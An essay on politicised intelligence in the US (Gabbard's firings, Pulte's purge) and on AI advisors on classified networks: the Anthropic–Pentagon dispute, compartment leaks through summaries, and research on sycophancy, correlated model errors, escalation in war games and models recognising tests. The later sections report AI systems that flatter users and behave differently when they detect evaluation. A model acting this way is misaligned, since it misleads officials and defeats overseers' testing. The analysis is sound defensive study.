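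The final version, of 7 April, added some nuance but kept the main conclusion. The FBI partly dissented because interviews with detained migrants led it to think that some Venezuelan officials were helping gang members move to the United States. The other agencies doubted the migrants, who had an incentive to say what their questioners wanted to hear.

In May, after a freedom of information request made the assessment public, Gabbard dismissed the council's acting chairman, Mike Collins, and his deputy, Maria Langan-Riekhof. Defense One's *US spy chief fires intelligence leaders who disputed Trump’s Venezuela-gang claims* (2025) reports that her office said she was ending the "weaponization and politicization" of intelligence. Her office accused the two of politicizing their work and called press accounts of Kent's emails false. Lillis's *Gabbard fires two senior intelligence officials focused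 on assessing threats to US* reports that critics told CNN such dismissals were stripping the agencies of expertise they needed.

The CSIS analysis gives an innocent explanation for Kent's first request. More than a month had passed, the FBI had conducted new interviews, and officials often ask analysts to look at a question again. The second email is much harder to defend because it justified a rewrite by citing the political trouble the document might cause. If the quotation is accurate, this was a failed attempt to order a rewrite directly. Although dismissing the authors could not change that assessment, it served as a warning to whoever would write the next one.

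The administration's general complaint has some basis. Curlee, a strong critic, accepts that the CIA's review of the 2016 election assessment identified real problems, including a rushed schedule and too much compartmentalisation. She objects to the punishments that went with the review, which included revoked security clearances and a criminal investigation of a former CIA director.

### The acting director

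Gabbard resigned in June 2026, and Trump chose Bill Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance agency, to run her office, ODNI, temporarily. Pulte had no background in intelligence. At the housing agency he had accused several prominent Democrats of mortgage fraud, and as of July none of those accusations had led to a prosecution that still stood.

He took over on 19 June and removed about 50 people in his first days (DiMolfetta, 2026, *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup*). *Gradually, and Then Suddenly* (Curlee and Feinberg, 2026) reports that at least 21 career staff lost their places on the National Intelligence Council.

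Trump said the office was "unnecessary and or too big" and that many people who had worked there under Presidents Obama and Biden "shouldn't be there". He also said an acting director was "less shackled" than a permanent one. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, objected that the country did not need a "weaponized" director. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the intelligence committee, said the White House had picked Pulte to supply the story it wanted. In *The Acting DNI and the Intelligence Office Trump Wants*, O'Neill (2026), a former CIA official, thought the appointment suggested that the office now had a more political purpose.

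Shrinking the office is defensible. Curlee and Feinberg themselves say that the office had achieved only modest improvements in analysis and that some people think its centres duplicate work done elsewhere. But Trump's second reason concerned whom the staff had served, and the aim of shrinking the office doesn't by itself explain such deep cuts to the council that writes the estimates. The critics base their case on Pulte's record and these removals, and did not identify an estimate that he ordered anyone to change.

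The Senate confirmed a permanent director, the federal prosecutor Jay Clayton, in a party-line vote on 28 July. *Trump official quietly begging employees back after brutal firings* (Lynch, 2026) cites an NBC News report that Clayton was asking some of the departed staff to return by November. He has also been in charge of AI policy at the White House since October, according to *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

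Some of the damage has continued after the people who caused it left. Banco and Landay (2026), in *US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say*, found that the CIA had stopped writing joint assessments with the council in 2025, during its quarrel with Gabbard, and had only partly resumed. Gabbard's office also briefly stopped sending reports to Congress after American military action in Iran in June 2025 and again after action in Venezuela in January 2026. Her staff had accused lawmakers of leaking.

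### Who gets to see the questions

An official in charge of an AI advisor could use all these methods more easily. An analyst who is asked the same question ten times will notice and may complain to an ombudsman, but a model asked in ten separate sessions may have no record of the earlier ones, so the official can keep the answer they prefer and delete the rest. If the model is sycophantic, a leading question may be enough to get that answer. If it still gives unwelcome answers, switching to another model is much easier than dismissing Collins was, and newspapers are unlikely to report it.

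When officials cite an AI advisor, they should therefore have to produce every other answer they received to the same question, not just a log of the one question behind the decision. If they consulted several models and one model's answer conflicted with the others, that answer should stay attached, like the State Department's dissent in 2002. Curlee wants Congress to require something similar for declassified intelligence, which would have to identify at least its date and the office that wrote it.

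These records need readers whom the official can't dismiss or cut off. A legislature's intelligence committee is the obvious choice, but Gabbard's office was able to stop its reports to Congress, so the committee would need direct access to the records by law. Its members would also have to read them. In October 2002 every member of Congress was entitled to read the dissents on Iraq, but very few went to the guarded room to do it. More of them would have seen the disagreements if these had been on the first page of the summary.

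## AI models as advisors on classified government networks

Human analysts drafted the key judgements of the Iraq estimate in 2002. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency would have AI co-workers within a couple of years. He said they would "help draft key judgments", edit analysts' writing and compare drafts with professional standards.

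Other parts of the US government already use AI advisors on classified networks. Some details became public in 2026, mainly because Anthropic and the Pentagon went to court after a dispute over what the military could do with Claude.

### Which models, and on what terms

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. Anthropic supplied it through Palantir, a data-analysis company, and Amazon's cloud business. Until the dispute, few other language models had approval for the Pentagon's classified networks, according to *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026).

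The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the terms on which the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work, from March 2025. Anthropic let the Pentagon use them to analyse foreign intelligence, do some intelligence collection and run offensive cyber operations. It banned two uses: mass surveillance of Americans, and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person deciding to.

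Both bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see what the military asked. Claude Gov's monitor scored the risk of each prompt, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not read the scores. The company therefore had much less control over how the military used Claude than over how ordinary customers use Claude Fable 5, where questions go through a filter. Filters cause trouble for officials too. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of its requests until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem.

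In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for purposes including logistics, military intelligence and automated decision-making, according to Biddle's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from eight companies on its classified networks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, but not Anthropic. The Pentagon wanted the models to help combine data and "augment warfighter decision-making" (quoted in Fudan University's *Drawing the Line*, 2026). The agreements cover any "lawful operational use".

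By September, military users of Maven, a Palantir system for sorting and analysing information, had OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok instead of Claude. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told reporters that these users liked ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both (Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), but he was not a neutral source because he had led the negotiations with Anthropic.

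Much is still secret. The Pentagon did not disclose the value of the eight agreements when it announced them, or which models would go onto the classified networks first, according to WinBuzzer's *Pentagon Clears 8 AI Firms for Classified IL6/IL7 Networks* (2026). Even the released contracts are hard to interpret. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) describes a clause asking for a model with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that the contract containing it was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI says that the clause came from a draft and that the company rejected the wording.

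### OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos

Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico designs nuclear weapons. In August 2025 it announced that o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers, was running on its supercomputer Venado (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). The laboratory had moved Venado to a classified network earlier that year. Researchers at two other nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share the machine under an agreement that OpenAI describes in *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*. ExecutiveGov lists the ageing of plutonium and protection against biological threats among Venado's research topics.

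At Los Alamos the model runs on the laboratory's machine instead of OpenAI's. This keeps nuclear secrets away from OpenAI, but it also prevents OpenAI from watching for misuse or cutting off a user. The laboratory has to do both, and it also has to guard a copy of the model's weights.

A model on an isolated network also goes out of date. The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier. The scientists' questions and the model's answers are secret, so outsiders can't tell how useful the model has been or how often its mistakes have affected the research.

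### How a summary can reveal a secret

Suppose the agency that taps the trade minister's telephone gives its government an AI advisor that can search all the agency's reports. The economist, who is not on the list for that telephone, asks how next month's talks are likely to go. She is entitled to ask this. The software finds the report that the minister plans to walk out, and the model writes that the talks will probably collapse because the minister intends to leave.

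The economist has now learned the secret without opening the report. The advisor could have revealed it by giving her only a probability. If everything she is allowed to read suggests a 30% chance of collapse and the advisor puts it at 95%, she can infer that the government has a source close to the minister.

Training a model on the reports causes the same problem and makes it harder to fix. During training, each document slightly changes a huge number of weights. The finished model holds no separate copy of a report that an administrator could put behind an access list, and the administrator cannot easily remove the report's contents from the model when an official loses access. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst who now runs an AI company, told German that if every analyst's AI assistant could draw on all of an agency's secrets, "compartmentalization goes out the window". He gave the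 example of an Iraq analyst who asks for the real names of the agency's sources in Asia.

### Three remedies and their costs

An agency could run a separate model for each compartment, trained only on that compartment's secrets. This is the safest arrangement, but no model could connect a fact in one compartment with a fact in another. To allow such connections, the agency could train a model for each combination of compartments a person might have access to, but ten compartments have 1,023 possible combinations.

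The second remedy is to filter what the software may search. When someone asks a question, the software searches only the documents that person may read and passes the relevant ones, along with the question, to an ordinary commercial model. This method is called retrieval-augmented generation, and according to German, the companies that serve American agencies mostly rely on it. The filter has to work before the model receives the documents, because instructing a model not to reveal a report it has already received is much less reliable.

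Filtering depends on accurate labels. If a cleared user saves a summary in a shared folder, the summary needs the same restrictions as its most secret source, as summaries that contained Ultra did. Filtering also doesn't solve the economist's problem, because nobody who knows this minister well will see the report. And if the advisor tells her that it found no sign of a walkout, she can't tell whether no evidence exists or it is in a compartment she can't access. A notice about hidden documents would help her but would reveal that they exist.

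Agencies can combine filtering with a third remedy, a ban on training any model on secrets. But the model then never learns the agency's jargon, or the patterns that an experienced analyst would recognise from years of secret reports. "You don't feed it enough and then it can't do its job," said Emily Harding, another former CIA analyst. German mentions a report that the Pentagon had discussed training models on secret data anyway, which drew immediate criticism.

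Filtering without secret training seems the best default, along with clearing a few analysts for several compartments so they can look for what the filter hides from everyone else. Some secure systems also delete questions and answers at the end of each session. This prevents one kind of leak but destroys the record an inspector would need to find out who asked what.

Security restrictions can easily remove most of the benefit of using AI. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official was describing GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot platform for unclassified work, which could not read their email or let them build agents. A gap that large tempts people to take work home, which would be a worse leak than most of those the restrictions prevent.

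### The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon were discussing whether to put Claude on GenAI.mil. The Pentagon told the company to remove its restrictions and allow all lawful uses. Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into every AI contract.

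Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave the company until 5 pm on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from military work, or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for securing essential supplies, to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile because the first implied that Claude was dangerous and the second that it was indispensable.

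Amodei refused on 26 February. At 3:47 pm the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred military contractors from any business with the company. He signed the formal decision on 3 March. The next morning Michael, who had written the memo justifying the decision, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

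Michael's memo argued that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. It also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned how a contractor used Claude in an operation. Press reports that Anthropic gave the appeals court suggest this was the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Before the ban, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the contractor's use of Claude.

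### Two rulings on one company

Hegseth used two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. The older law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system. The evidence showed that Anthropic can't access, change or shut down a model after delivering it, and the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model. Lin found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. She also noted that the government was discussing Mythos with Anthropic, which made little sense if it feared sabotage.

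On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one under a broader law from 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" may manipulate a product so that it fails to work as its user wants. The majority held that such manipulation needs no bad motive. It accepted that Anthropic might have no remote switch, but pointed out that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version. It added that the military can't use models "trapped in amber". It also found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions.

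The majority's point about new versions is correct, but it applies to every AI supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the law required deliberate deception and did not cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. She warned that under the majority's reading, Anthropic's replacement could face the same threat if it refused a demand.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as open in November, and the label under the 2018 law stands for now. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree to rehear the case because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

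A victory might not bring the military's business back. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed at the start of September, and about a week later Michael said that 90% of the classified work had moved. In October Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that Claude had "already been replaced" with no effect on operations (Stan (2026), in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*), though he had a reason to say so because Palantir supplies Maven.

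### Whether a supplier may limit what a government asks

The two sides agree on more than they appear to in public. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its suppliers, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch to another one. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who supports the Pentagon, accepts that a company may decline the government's business (Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*). They disagree about what a company may demand if it remains a supplier and what the government may do to one that refuses.

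The Pentagon's main argument is that laws and elected leaders should decide how the armed forces fight, and that nobody elected Anthropic. The Pentagon also needs to know in advance that its tools will work. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to either ban. If that is accurate, it is the Pentagon's best practical point, since an officer under missile attack can't wait for a software company's permission. Anthropic has no technical control, so the danger is smaller than Michael's memo suggested, but an officer would still have to choose between breaking the contract and waiting.

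Anthropic replied that it knew how its models fail, and it thought Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably. This is a technical claim, like an aircraft maker's warning about how much load a wing can carry, and the military can test it for itself. Anthropic's argument about surveillance was also partly technical, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than the user intended. But Anthropic also argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible. That is a reason for Congress to change the law, and a supplier has no special authority on the question. Like any company, Anthropic may still refuse to sell for moral reasons.

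The Pentagon had a much weaker case for punishing Anthropic's refusal than for buying elsewhere, since it had other suppliers and could have ended the contract. Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* summarises the company's argument that the ruling exposes American firms to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand. A supplier that fears being labelled a supply risk may also keep quiet about faults in its model that the military needs to know about.

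A rule allowing "all lawful uses" is still a limit, and the FBI's improper searches of Section 702 messages showed that somebody has to check that users obey such limits. An inspector with access to the logs could do this for a military AI advisor. If the government had agreed to any of the supplier's restrictions, the same inspector could enforce them without the supplier seeing users' questions.

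### Models that agree with the user

An official who gets permission to ask a question may still get a poor answer. Sycophancy is the best-studied of the weaknesses that matter for advice. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) took problems from recent mathematics competitions, changed them so that the statement to prove was false, and asked models for a proof. GPT-5, the best model tested, went along with the false statement 29% of the time, and some weaker models did so in most cases. Better models therefore seem to be less sycophantic, but GPT-5 is old by the standards of late 2026, and a bad foreign policy is harder to recognise than a false theorem.

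Wording also matters. *Ask Don't Tell* (2026), by Dubois and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, found that models were more sycophantic when users stated a view than when they put the same content as a question, and that sycophancy increased with how certain the user sounded. Having the model turn the statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. An official should therefore ask "Will Cubans join a landing?" instead of writing "I'm convinced that Cubans will join a landing." An aide could easily do the rewriting, preferably one who doesn't know which answer the official wants.

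Users may not want protection from sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Myra Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, with human advisers on personal dilemmas. The models endorsed what the user had done about 50% more often than people did. In experiments with 1,604 participants, those who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right, rated the answers as better and trusted the model more. If ministers react in the same way and can choose their own AI advisor, they will tend to choose a sycophantic one.

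### Second opinions from similar models

The Pentagon now has several companies' models, and Michael said it had been a mistake to depend on one company, because the best model changes every month. The Pentagon could also check one model's answers against another's, but this only helps if the models make different mistakes.

Kim, Garg, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested whether models make the same mistakes in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the three wrong answers would produce agreement about 33% of the time. Models from the same company had more similar errors. So did larger and more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. The newest models are therefore less likely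 to be wrong, but when one is, checking with a second one may be less likely to reveal the error.

Suppose two models each get 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 1% of questions. If the second is also wrong on half of the questions the first gets wrong, both will be wrong on 5%, and an official who trusts their agreement will be misled up to five times as often as expected. A second copy of the same model is an even worse check because it has the same training.

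Using one model to grade another doesn't avoid this. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Shashwat Goel and colleagues (2025) found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in ability. This is another reason to check important answers against a source other than a model.

### Advice in a crisis

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games against each other. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, but full-scale nuclear attacks were rare. No model chose to give in or withdraw, however badly it was losing, though some did reduce the violence.

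These results are alarming, but we can learn fairly little from them about advice. The models were playing leaders in an invented crisis, with nuclear weapons on the list of moves, and no human players faced the same games for comparison. An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Max Lamparth and colleagues, compared how 214 national security experts and simulated teams of GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to a hypothetical crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts made similar choices overall but differed significantly on particular actions.

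Benjamin Jensen and colleagues (2025) asked seven models for recommendations, which is closer to what an advisor does. Experts wrote the 400 scenarios in their *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark*, which cover military escalation, intervention, alliances and cooperation. Qwen2 72B, Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smallest Llama model recommended escalation significantly more often than GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Models also often recommended more forceful action to the United States or Britain than to China or Russia in the same position.

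All seven are several generations old, so their successors may not have the same biases. Payne's much newer models show that greater ability doesn't automatically bring restraint. The differences between models also make it easier for officials to find one that gives the answer they want. An agency could use the benchmark's method to check its own advisor, by swapping the countries in a question to see whether the advice changes.

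### When the model recognises a test

All these experiments assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does at work, which is increasingly doubtful. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, would pick out the test about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and about 92% for people.

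Newer models may recognise tests without mentioning it. Graves describes a technique from Anthropic that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. The translations suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview identified situations as tests more often than their answers showed. The translations are partial and could be wrong, but they are evidence that reading a model's answers is not enough to tell whether it has recognised a test.

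Suppose a model flatters its user in 20% of real conversations but never when it detects signs of a test, and it detects them in 90% of tests. Testers will find flattery in 2% of cases. If the next version detects signs of a test in 95% of tests and is otherwise identical, testers will find flattery in 1% of cases. They may then report that the developer has halved the problem, even though the model flatters real users as often as before.

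The test can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. A model that recognises one of Payne's crises as a game may use nuclear weapons freely because nobody can get hurt, as a person playing a board game might. Testers can't tell in which direction to correct the result without knowing what the model took the situation to be.

An agency can partly avoid the problem by having analysts separately answer a sample of questions that officials have actually asked, then comparing their answers with the model's. Graves also recommends rechecking a model regularly after it enters service, as agencies do with cleared staff, and keeping a record of every product the model helped produce. If a fault appears six months later, the developer can repair the model, but only the agency can work out which of its estimates relied on the faulty advice and correct them.
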